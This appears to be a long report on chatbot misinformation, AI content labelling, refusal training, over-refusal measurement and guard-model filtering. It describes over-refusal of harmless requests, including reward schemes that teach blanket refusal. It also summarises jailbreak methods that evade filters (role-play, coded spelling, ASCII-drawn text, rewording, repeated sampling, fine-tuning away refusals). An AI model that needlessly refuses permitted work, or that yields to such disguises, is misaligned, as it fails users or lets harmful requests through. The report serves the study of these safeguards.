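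Chatbots' election answers have probably improved since January 2024, when a panel of testers rated more than half of them inaccurate. PBS reported that four of the five chatbots tested wrongly said Nevadans could not register to vote in the last weeks before an election, although the state allows registration on election day. The audits used different questions and standards, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

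### Do corrections reach the chatbot?

Publishing a correction helps if the chatbot finds it. Full Fact asked the models its questions again after each fact check appeared. Every model that had taken a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window for a real one changed its answer. But Grok still described a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as genuine. In another case, it corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani but wrongly added that he was not the mayor of New York.

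A provider can't rely on fact-checkers alone, because they check only a small number of claims and publish hours or days later. It can also retrieve official pages directly, give recent corrections more weight and retest questions that its service has answered wrongly. In response to NPR's test, Microsoft took the simpler step of stopping Bing from generating AI summaries for the queries it had failed. That removes the known errors but doesn't show that Bing would handle new false stories better.

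Even a good correction does not help a user who has already closed the chat. Newspapers print corrections for all their readers, but chatbot users are generally not told when an earlier answer was wrong. For serious mistakes, such as a wrong voting deadline, a provider could search its logs and notify the affected users. This would require it to keep and search conversations, which would reduce users' privacy.

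### What a label can show

Generated pictures of Maduro's arrest spread within hours of the real event. One showed him on a tarmac with American troops. AAP's *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos* reports that Google's detector for its SynthID watermark identified the picture as made with Google's own tools. This was enough to show that the picture was fake, because it was presented as a photograph of the arrest.

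A missing watermark doesn't prove that a picture is a real photograph. The picture may come from an AI tool that adds no watermark, or it may have lost its mark in editing. Donald Trump posted a picture of Maduro aboard the USS Iwo Jima on the same day, and no AI label could have proved that it was genuine. To confirm that a picture is genuine, people need evidence of where it came from, such as a signed record from the camera or a second photograph of the same scene.

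A label also doesn't help with real footage that has a false caption. Several errors in Full Fact's list involved such footage, including footage of a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia that Grok said was in Tel Aviv. Doubts about AI can also discredit genuine pictures. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that Grok repeatedly told a user that a real photograph of the Glasgow fire was AI-generated.

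An "AI-generated" label on text shows even less about whether the content is accurate. If someone uses a chatbot to help write an accurate warning about contaminated water, the label might lead readers to ignore it. A false warning that a person typed by hand would have no label.

### Mandatory labels in China and the EU

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require providers to put a visible or audible label on content that could confuse the public, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata of users' posts. They then mark a post as AI-generated if they find the hidden label, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if they detect other traces. A user can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must first explain the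 user's obligations and must keep a record for at least six months.

*China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China ordered platforms to remove more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 items for missing labels. The count of items does not measure how many were false, since unlabelled content might break the rules even if it is harmless, and a false report would satisfy them if it were labelled.

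Chinese police also act against the false claims themselves. OECD's *Chinese Police Crack Down on AI-Generated Misinformation Online* (2026) describes cases in Gansu and Henan provinces in which people used AI to fabricate videos and reports of war and disasters. The police issued warnings, deleted the content and imposed administrative penalties. On 30 April, the Cyberspace Administration began a four-month campaign against AI-generated disinformation and other malicious content, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). In June, the regulator announced penalties for accounts that had used AI to invent military stories, according to Jiang's *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (2026). It objected that the stories misled the public and also that they damaged the military's image, which accurate reports can do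 too.

In the European Union, the labelling duties in Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. Organisations must disclose that the deepfakes they publish are artificial. They must also disclose when text that informs the public about matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to give providers of generators that were on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. Labels under both the Chinese and the European rules indicate how content was made and do not certify that it is true.

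### How much harm do false answers do?

The audits count wrong answers, but a wrong answer does harm only if someone believes it and it affects what they think or do. Chatbots are still a minor source of news. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, 10% of respondents used them for news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The figure was 7% a year earlier.

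Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. AI makes false content easier to produce, but there was already far more of it than anyone could read, and people's attention and demand limit its spread. Better fakes may add little, because crude ones already work on people who want to believe them. Personalised falsehoods still have to reach their targets, and political messages usually change few minds. These are good arguments about the supply of posts and pictures, but they apply less well when a chatbot answers a question wrongly, because the user asked for the information and is paying attention.

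*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a survey and a series of randomised trials on how people in the UK use AI for political information. About 13% of eligible voters had used AI to inform their choice in the week before the 2024 general election. In the trials, which involved 2,858 people, those who researched political issues with a chatbot came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, as much as those who searched the internet. Chatbots can evidently leave the average user better informed even if they make some mistakes.

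The results are less reassuring when somebody sets a chatbot up to persuade. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants, and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%. The models persuaded people largely by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. The conversations shifted voters' preferences by more than video advertisements typically do, and some of the chatbots' claims were false.

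The findings are compatible because the AISI participants wanted to learn about an issue, whereas these chatbots had instructions to persuade people. Persuasion experiments also pay people to have a conversation that many would avoid or abandon at home. They show how a campaign could influence an attentive voter, but not how many voters it could reach.

On this evidence, fears that ordinary chatbots are swinging national elections with false answers are overstated. Harm to individuals is easier to establish. A voter given an outdated registration deadline can lose the chance to vote, and a man falsely named as a killer by a chatbot can face threats the same day. Measures of average political knowledge would not detect either harm.

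## Training a model to refuse or to answer safely

After its first round of training, a language model will continue almost any text, including a threat or a fake news report. How developers score its responses in later training largely determines whether the finished model is careless, useful, or so cautious that it refuses requests from honest users.

### From a written policy to a trained refusal

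Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI does this. The training has four steps:

1. Policy: the company writes a document for each category of risk, such as illicit behaviour or privacy, that separates safe answers from unsafe ones.
2. Examples: a model receives sample prompts together with the policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer to each. A second model, acting as a judge, removes the unsafe answers. People can also write or choose the preferred answers.
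3. Fine-tuning: the company trains its model to reproduce the remaining examples. It leaves the policy out of the prompt at this stage, so the model has to learn to apply the policy from memory.
4. Reinforcement learning: the model writes new answers, a separate reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Providers use human judgement at several points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, mentions crowd workers who choose between answers, evaluate their safety and try to provoke bad answers.

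### Why penalising harm alone produces refusals

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot how car thieves work. Ninety-five are curious or worried about their own cars, and five want to steal one. The model cannot tell them apart, so it has to treat them all the same.

Suppose the developer deducts one point for every answer that helps a thief and ignores everything else. If five answers would help thieves, a model that answers everyone scores −5, while one that refuses everyone scores 0. Refusing everyone would still score higher if there were only one thief among a million people. A model trained on this score therefore learns to refuse any request with the slightest chance of causing harm.

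Now suppose the developer also awards one point for every honest user the model helps. Answering everyone earns 95 − 5 = 90 points, so the model learns to answer. If the developer considers a theft much worse than an unanswered question and deducts 20 points for each thief helped, answering everyone earns 95 − 100 = −5 points, and refusing everyone scores higher again. The two policies score equally when the penalty is 19 points. The developer has to choose this penalty, or something equivalent to it, and testing cannot show which choice is correct.

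### Judging the answer instead of the request

Both strategies in the car theft example are crude, because the model either answers in full or refuses. OpenAI trained its earlier models, including o3, roughly this way, to answer or refuse depending on what the user seemed to intend. For GPT-5, it introduced safe-completion training, which scores the answer instead of classifying the request. The model can answer directly, give general information without operational detail, or decline while explaining why and suggesting alternatives.

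During reinforcement learning, each answer receives a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product of the two. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, for instance by offering a safer alternative.

OpenAI's policy also uses car theft as an example. If a user asks for car thieves' most effective strategies, the two methods work as follows.

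Under refusal training, the result depends on how the model interprets the question. OpenAI's older policy required the model to refuse prompts that requested instructions for wrongdoing or too closely resembled such a request. When a worried car owner and a thief ask the same question, the model refuses both if it treats the question as such a request, and answers both in full if it treats it as ordinary curiosity.

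Under safe-completion training, the policy asks whether the answer would make the crime materially easier. It allows a broad overview of commonly known methods. With invented scores, the possible answers might compare like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
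| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Overview of well-known methods, with advice on protection | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The policy favours a safe overview unless the user reveals a harmful intention. If someone writes that they want to steal a neighbour's car, for example, the model must politely refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

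Multiplying the scores has a drawback when the overview is no longer allowed. The best safe answer is then the refusal with advice, which scores 0.40, but the slightly too detailed overview may still score higher if the safety grader treats it as a minor violation. A developer can prevent this by making the safety score fall more steeply.

The method also suits some kinds of harmful content better than others. Instructions become more dangerous as they become more detailed, so a grader can judge them from the text. But a grader cannot tell from the text of the invented riot report described earlier whether the user means to deceive anyone, and therefore would need another reason to prefer a version set in a fictional town.

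### How much better is it?

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a small reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in design, data and general ability as well as safety training. They took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, generated four answers to each and used a model to grade them.

GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In a controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to ambiguous prompts safer but left the overall results for harmless and malicious prompts about the same.

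Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They used their own judgement, without OpenAI's policy.

| Reviewers' verdict | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Answer is the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Helpfulness improved substantially, but safety improved so little in the controlled comparison that Yuan and colleagues treat the two versions as equally safe. The remaining unsafe answers were also less harmful. In a separate test on 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

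OpenAI ran these tests on its own method, and one of the scales favours that method. The automatic grader gave a bare refusal the lowest helpfulness score, 1 out of 4, and gave 2 to a response that added safety education or general guidance. In the controlled comparison, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point, but part of that rise may come from refusals with better explanations. Those refusals are an improvement, but a smaller one than the scores indicate.

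The prompts came from four categories: illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive personal information. So the results are good evidence about practical help with crime, but not about election lies or rumours.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes another alternative to a bare refusal, besides safe completions. It would keep the boundary between requests a model refuses and those it answers, but steer the refusals towards explanations and constructive suggestions. That would help a user understand a refusal, but the model would still refuse harmless requests that fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

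### From detailed rules to judgement

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a general description of how its models should behave, but grades answers in each risk category against separate internal policies. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address.

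Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed much of the detailed style guidance and added advice on using context, such as earlier conversations, to work out what a user wants. Firm safety boundaries remain. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully follow the new version.

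The change is smaller than it sounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. The absolute prohibitions are the same, and the order of priority among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users is essentially unchanged. He also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases.

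The difficult cases are those where the values conflict. When a user asks for a post warning neighbours about an unconfirmed bank failure, faithfulness to the user's intent favours writing it, while harm minimisation favours caution. A model could satisfy both by writing a post that makes clear which claims are unconfirmed. The model has to learn this answer from examples, because a list of five values is not enough to produce it.

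Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution, and the company trains its models towards the values in it. Mowshowitz says the constitution emphasises character and virtue, in contrast to the Model Spec's rules of action. He thinks the October revision of the Model Spec widened this difference, partly because OpenAI removed or cut back passages about kindness, curiosity and love of humanity.

Judgement is better than fixed rules for requests whose meaning depends on context, such as a violent scene in a novel, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can test whether a model follows a rule such as "link to the election authority when asked for a polling date", but two reasonable graders may disagree about whether an answer showed enough care. Providers should therefore keep precise rules where a mistake would have serious consequences and the right response is known, and rely on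 judgement elsewhere.

### Measuring over-refusal

A model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer, so a low rate of harmful answers means little without the rate of over-refusal, which is how often the model refuses harmless requests. The usual test uses harmless and harmful prompts that share alarming words, such as "How do photographers shoot a crowd at night?" and "How could a gunman shoot a crowd at night?" A model should refuse only the second, but one that reacts to the words "shoot" and "crowd" refuses both.

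Testers count harmful answers and needless refusals separately. China's national standard follows this principle by requiring a bank of questions that a service should answer.

Harmless-sounding words need testing as well. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts built around 2,646 technical terms from finance, healthcare and law to train and test a guard model. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value a lender assigns to an asset. A question about how to hide large haircuts is therefore a request for help with deception, but a model that has learned only the everyday meaning will miss this. The researchers also created harmless prompts about the same subjects, so that a model cannot succeed by flagging every prompt that contains a technical term.

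The labels in such tests can be debatable. Choi and colleagues label as harmful a prompt that asks how to make a risk-free profit by betting with several bookmakers, though they acknowledge in their explanation that this isn't always illegal. A model that answers it fails the test, although many people would call a refusal excessive. They kept an example only if at least two of three models assigned it to the same category, which removed 4.8% of the specialist prompts they had generated. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes some of the ambiguous requests on which over-refusal is most likely.

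### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Anthropic tests its models on single prompts that are clearly harmful, clearly benign or ambiguous, and on longer conversations in which a simulated user gradually steers towards harm. Its harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely, and the harmful-answer rate is the rest. Its over-refusal rate is the share of benign requests that the model declines.

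In the reviewer test by Yuan and colleagues, the harmful-answer rate is the share of answers that people rated unsafe. The test measures over-refusal only indirectly, through the helpfulness comparison, which a needless refusal is likely to lose.

| Model | Harmful answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking (2025) | 10%, compared with 15% for o3 | More helpful than o3 in 56% of comparisons, less helpful in 32% |
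| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Safer handling of unsafe requests than GPT-5.6 Sol | Fewer needless refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Low rate, similar to Opus 4.8 | Among the lowest rates of recent models |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Somewhat more than recent Claude models | Rare |

Every prompt in the test behind the 10% figure concerned illicit behaviour or something close to it, so the figure is not the rate for ordinary ChatGPT use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise bases its main safe-completion tests on "challenging prompts", with separate tests for users under 18 and for agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, also includes tests with challenging prompts. The rows for the two companies can't be ranked against each other, because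 the prompts and the definitions of an unsafe answer differ.

A newer model is not always better at both handling harmful requests and answering benign ones. Fable 5.1 rarely refuses benign requests, but it handles harmful ones slightly worse than other recent Claude models. For hacking-related requests to its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious ones much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

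Anthropic ran the harmful-request tests on Fable 5.1 without the finished product's extra safeguards. The safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer website, improved the results. A company that builds on the model without those instructions should therefore expect more harmful answers than claude.ai users get.

Gray Swan, an outside security company, tested the model's cybersecurity safeguards with an automated attacker that sought information on 100 harmful and 100 ambiguous questions. It obtained useful answers to none of the harmful questions and two of the ambiguous ones. The result is reassuring for cybersecurity, but it reflects the whole system and doesn't show how much refusal training contributed.

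### Where trained refusals fail

Refusal training makes a model more likely to refuse a harmful request but does not guarantee that it will. If a model refuses a certain request 99% of the time, and each attempt is independent, somebody who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not fully independent, but a provider that tests each prompt only once will still miss some failures.

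Small changes in wording can also change the response. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model refused the one that sounded more like a plan but answered the one that resembled an engineering exercise. Choi and colleagues got GPT-4o to write harmful prompts for their dataset by making a minor change to their instructions. A user's claims about themselves can have a similar effect. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify.

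The user's language also affects refusal rates, as it did for the political refusals described earlier. A provider that tests refusals only in English cannot assume the same rates in Swahili or in conversations that switch between languages.

A new version of a model can also refuse harmful requests less often than earlier ones, and external filters can hide the change. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening when its external classifiers were switched off. Earlier test models, such as those for GPT-6 Astra, had refused such requests more often. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Every version had refused these requests with the production safeguards on, so testing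 only the finished service would have missed the problem. Providers should therefore test models both with and without their filters.

Refusals are harder to preserve in open-weight models, because anyone with a copy can weaken them by training the model further. A company can even do this by accident when it adapts a model for customer service. The original developer's refusal rates no longer apply to the modified model, so whoever offers it needs to repeat the tests for both harmful answers and over-refusal.

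## Filtering and flagging at scale

No provider could pay people to read a billion messages a day, so large services check every message with cheap software first. They pass suspicious ones to slower, more expensive tools, and then to human reviewers at the last stage.

### From keyword lists to human reviewers

The cheapest tool is a keyword list. Software marks any message that contains a word or phrase on the list. The provider can add a new slogan within minutes, and anyone with access to the list can tell why the software marked a message. China's national standard sets a minimum size for such lists. But the software matches words regardless of their meaning. If the list contains "kill", it marks "I'm going to kill him at chess tonight" and passes "You know what happens to people who talk to the police". A user can also avoid a match by writing "k1ll".

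A small classifier takes the whole text into account. Developers train it on labelled examples to score new texts, for example 0.83 for harassment. Perspective API, a once widely used tool for moderating comments, produces such scores. A classifier would probably allow the chess player's text, but it often confuses a text's subject with its attitude. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) cites earlier research in which hate speech classifiers treated the names of minority groups and features of African American English as signs of toxicity.

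A guard model can apply a written policy. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, takes a text and a rule and estimates the probability that the text breaks the rule. As with SingGuard, the provider can change the rule without retraining the model. Guard models often miss harm that only a specialist would recognise. Choi and colleagues also give the example of a user who asks how to conduct *voir dire*, the questioning of potential jurors, so as to exclude people with diverse viewpoints, which reads like a routine question about court procedure. They trained their own guard model on such material, and on a test labelled by experts it beat WildGuard, a leading guard model, by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on answers.

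The wording of a filter's instructions also affects its verdicts. Waibl and colleagues asked general-purpose models to act as filters, giving them either a very short instruction or a longer description of the task. GPT-5.2 classified 93.9% of prompts correctly with the short version and 86.1% with the long one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 74.5% correctly with the short version and 84.5% with the long one. A provider that rewrites its policy therefore needs to test the filter again, even if the new text means the same as the old.

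Human reviewers can read the rest of the conversation, look at the account's history and ask a colleague. They apply written guidelines, but two careful reviewers may still disagree about a borderline case. Human review is also slow. In *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators labelling harmful content each managed about 25 items an hour from scratch and about 90 when a language model suggested the labels. The suggestions agreed with the human labels for only 70% of prompts and 63% of answers, so a tired reviewer who accepted them all would approve many mistakes.

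### Thresholds and severity tiers

A provider must set a threshold to turn a score into a decision. At a threshold of 0.7, a message scoring 0.71 triggers the control and one scoring 0.69 does not. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but also produces more false alarms. Qwen3Guard's loose and strict modes work like two thresholds. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, the model's 8-billion-parameter version detected 82.3% of harmful prompts in loose mode and 94.9% in strict mode.

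A single threshold still gives a crude insult and a bomb threat the same response. Severity tiers allow different responses. FlexGuard, the guard model that Ding and colleagues developed, gives each text a score from 0 to 100, which falls into one of five tiers. This table shows how its instructions for labelling prompts apply to violence and misinformation:

| Tier | Score | Violence | Misinformation | Suggested response |
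|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0–20 | Abstract discussion | Abstract discussion | Answer normally |
| Low | 21–40 | Mild mention, no move towards action | Mild mention, no move towards action | Answer normally |
| Moderate | 41–60 | Intent to harm, but no method | Unverified claim in a high-risk field | Answer with a warning |
| High | 61–80 | Request for tools, a time or a place | Wrong medical, investment or security guidance | Refuse and offer a safe alternative |
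| Extreme | 81–100 | Request for a complete plan | Forged official source, or causing panic | Refuse |

The provider can set the threshold at 20, 40 or 60, depending on how strict it wants to be. A homework helper for children might use 20 and a tool for crime novelists 60.

Ding and colleagues tested several guard models under all three settings. On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 score fell from 83.0 under the strict setting to 67.1 under the loose one, even though the researchers adjusted its threshold for each setting. FlexGuard's fell only from 84.0 to 78.3. FlexGuard had an advantage because the researchers used the same tier descriptions to train it and to label the test data. They tested only English text.

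The tiers work well for some rumours. An unconfirmed report that the tap water is contaminated would probably count as moderate, and the user would get an answer with a warning. But true reports can also cause panic, and a filter cannot determine whether a report is true. The violence tiers rate the request more than the danger the person poses, so a user who says he wants to hurt his classmates but asks for no method is only in the moderate tier. A provider that uses these tiers should also flag such messages for human review.

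### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Chatbots usually display an answer as they write it, so if a filter waits for the complete answer, the user may already have read the harmful part. The filter can instead check after every token (a word or part of a word), but half a sentence is often impossible to judge. For example, "To kill the" could continue with "process on your computer".

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose holding each new sentence of a chatbot's reply in a buffer until a guard model approves it. While the user reads the first sentence, the guard model checks the second and the chatbot writes the third, so the user notices a delay only at the start.

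Across five test sets, SentGuard detected 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly interrupted 7.41% of harmless ones. On WildGuardTest, one of the five, it detected 88.7% within two sentences, compared with 52.8% for a version of Qwen3Guard that checks every token. Their false alarm rates there were similar, at 4.5% and 4.0%.

False alarms are the main difficulty, because every extra check is another chance to stop a harmless answer. If a guard model wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, and its mistakes are independent, it will interrupt about 18% of harmless 20-sentence answers. A provider should therefore measure false alarms per answer, as Yu and colleagues do, rather than per sentence.

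*Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes StreamGuard, a guard model that estimates from the beginning of an answer whether the likely continuation will be harmful. It can stop dangerous instructions before the first useful step, but it could also wrongly stop a history of a bombing that was about to move from the bomber's preparations to the trial.

### What BELLS-O measured

BELLS-O, the benchmark by Waibl and colleagues, compares filters by detection, false alarms, speed and cost. Its prompt set has 100 harmful prompts in each of 11 categories, plus 300 harmless ones. The harmful prompts were written by hand, taken from existing datasets or generated by an uncensored model. A second set tests whether filters recognise harmful answers. It has 100 harmful pairs of prompt and answer in each of ten categories, plus 300 harmless pairs, and a model generated all the answers. This set omits hate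 speech because the hateful prompts are mostly statements, and an answer that merely agrees with one adds little harm.

Two categories are especially relevant here. "Physical Harm" covers violence, weapons and instructions for injuring people. "Harmful Manipulation" covers misinformation, scams, fraud, phishing and psychological manipulation, so its rate is not a detection rate for false claims alone. The researchers didn't check whether the harmful claims in the answers were false. There is no political category, so the scores don't measure detection of most of the political entries on China's list.

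This table gives results for eight of the 23 systems that checked answers. The researchers measured speed and cost with one text at a time.

| System | All harm | Physical Harm | Harmful Manipulation | False alarms | Seconds per check | Cost per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 96.1% | 99.0% | 95.0% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.01 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 95.8% | 99.0% | 90.0% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.09 |
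| GPT-5.2 | 95.4% | 99.8% | 89.2% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.95 |
| Lakera Guard | 93.9% | 98.0% | 94.0% | 14.0% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.1% | 97.0% | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.66 | $0.39 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 82.3% | 94.0% | 53.0% | 2.7% | 0.32 | $0.10 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 69.9% | 93.0% | 32.0% | 0.7% | 0.32 | Free |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.0% | 57.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.04 | $0.03 |

Most of these systems catch violent answers, but their detection rates for manipulative ones range from 4% to 95%. OpenAI's free tool misses 7% of violent answers and 68% of manipulative ones. A provider that tested it only on violence would think it nearly as good as the best systems. Across all 23 systems, the average detection rate was 95.3% for Physical Harm, 77.9% for Harmful Manipulation and 71.5% for the hardest category, which covers plagiarism, fake credentials and spam.

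ShieldGemma is fast and cheap to run and raised no false alarms, but it let through more than four fifths of the harmful answers. Ministral 3B detected the most, but it flagged 6.9% of the harmless answers. Its lead may also be overstated, because a modified model from the same developer, Mistral, generated the test answers. In an early run on prompts, Ministral's detection rate dropped from 97% to 94% after the researchers paraphrased the generated text, probably because it had recognised the style of a related model. The researchers also paraphrased the harmful answers.

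Small differences in the table mean little because each category contains only 100 harmful pairs, so a rate can easily be several points too high or too low. A measured false alarm rate of 0.0% on 300 harmless pairs is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%, which would mean about 13 million false alarms a day on a billion daily messages. The rate in actual use could be higher still, since BELLS-O contains no borderline texts.

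At the measured prices, a billion checks would cost about $950,000 with GPT-5.2 and $86,000 with Qwen3Guard, or about $11,000 if the provider ran Qwen3Guard on many texts at once. Specialised guard models such as Qwen3Guard match the best general-purpose models on ordinary harmful content and are typically about five times faster.

Disguised requests are harder to filter. Waibl and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, such as role-play and coded spelling, and included harmless requests in the same disguises. Lakera Guard detected 95.3% of the harmful requests but flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones, so it seems to have reacted mostly to the disguise. GPT-5.2 detected 90.5% of the harmful requests and flagged 15.9% of the harmless ones. When the researchers drew the words of a request using keyboard characters, half of the systems detected less than 12% of the harmful requests.

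### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service handles 1 billion messages a day, of which 1 million (1 in 1,000) are harmful. Its filter detects 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It therefore catches 950,000 harmful messages, misses 50,000, and wrongly flags 9.99 million harmless ones. Only about 9% of its flags are correct, even though it classifies about 99% of all messages correctly.

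The provider can send the flagged messages to a second filter and act only on those it also flags. Suppose the second filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%, and its errors are independent of the first filter's.

| Stage | Harmful messages | Harmless messages | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 | 0.1% |
| After the first filter | 950,000 | 9,990,000 | 8.7% |
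| After the second filter | 855,000 | 199,800 | 81% |

The second filter removes 98% of the false alarms, but total detection falls to 85.5%, so 145,000 harmful messages get through. The provider could instead run both filters on every message and act if either flags it. That would catch 99.5% of the harmful messages but flag almost 30 million harmless ones. No arrangement of the same two filters improves both the detection rate and the number of false alarms.

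The number of flags also determines how many reviewers the provider needs. At 90 items an hour, a reviewer checks 720 in an eight-hour day. Checking every flag from the first filter would take about 15,200 reviewers a day, and checking only those that remain after the second would take about 1,500. A simple yes or no might go faster than the detailed labels that annotators assigned in the FlexGuard study, but reading a long conversation would take longer.

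The problem is worse for rarer kinds of harm. If only 1 message in 100,000 contained a serious threat, the first filter would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 threats but also flag almost 10 million harmless messages. Fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct, which is a good reason not to punish users automatically for a single flag.

### When two filters make the same mistakes

The 81% figure holds only if the second filter's mistakes are independent of the first's. In practice, both filters receive the same text, and both may misclassify a joke about killing someone at chess. Many guard models are also trained on the same examples. Yu et al., Ding et al. and Choi et al. all used Aegis 2.0, a public collection of labelled conversations, to train their models. If its labels are wrong for some kind of text, the models from all three groups may make the same mistake.

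*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%.

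These results come from outside content moderation. A yes-or-no filter can give only one wrong answer to any message, so the important question is whether filters fail on the same messages. Karne found that filters tend to miss the harmful requests that the model itself fails to refuse, which suggests that they often do.

If the two filters' errors overlap moderately, so that the second repeats a fifth of the first's false alarms instead of a fiftieth, about 2 million harmless messages remain flagged and only 30% of the flags are right. Overlap can also improve detection, because the harmful messages that the first filter caught are probably the easier ones. The second may then confirm more than 90% of them, which would raise total detection somewhat above 85.5%.

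A provider should therefore measure the two filters together on the same labelled messages. It can also give the second filter different information, because a filter that receives the whole conversation is more likely to correct the first filter's mistakes than one that receives only the same sentence.

### What DeepSeek's filter added

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is one of the few publications to report results for the same model with and without its filter. In DeepSeek's service, software compares each user's message with a keyword list. If it finds a match, it sends the message and the answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with a policy of 11 numbered standards. V3 explains which standards the answer breaks, if any, and the system can then retract the answer.

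DeepSeek tested this arrangement with 1,120 risky questions, half in Chinese and half in English, then tested them again with jailbreak instructions added. GPT-4o graded the responses, and its grades matched human grades more than 95% of the time on a sample. "Rejected" covers refusals by the model and blocks by the filter.

| Model and questions | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, with filter | Rejected, no filter | Rejected, with filter |
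|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, direct questions | 25.2% | 8.5% | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| R1, jailbreaks | 85.9% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 87.3% |
| V3, direct questions | 17.6% | 5.3% | 8.1% | 25.4% |
| V3, jailbreaks | 36.4% | 2.3% | 8.9% | 46.5% |

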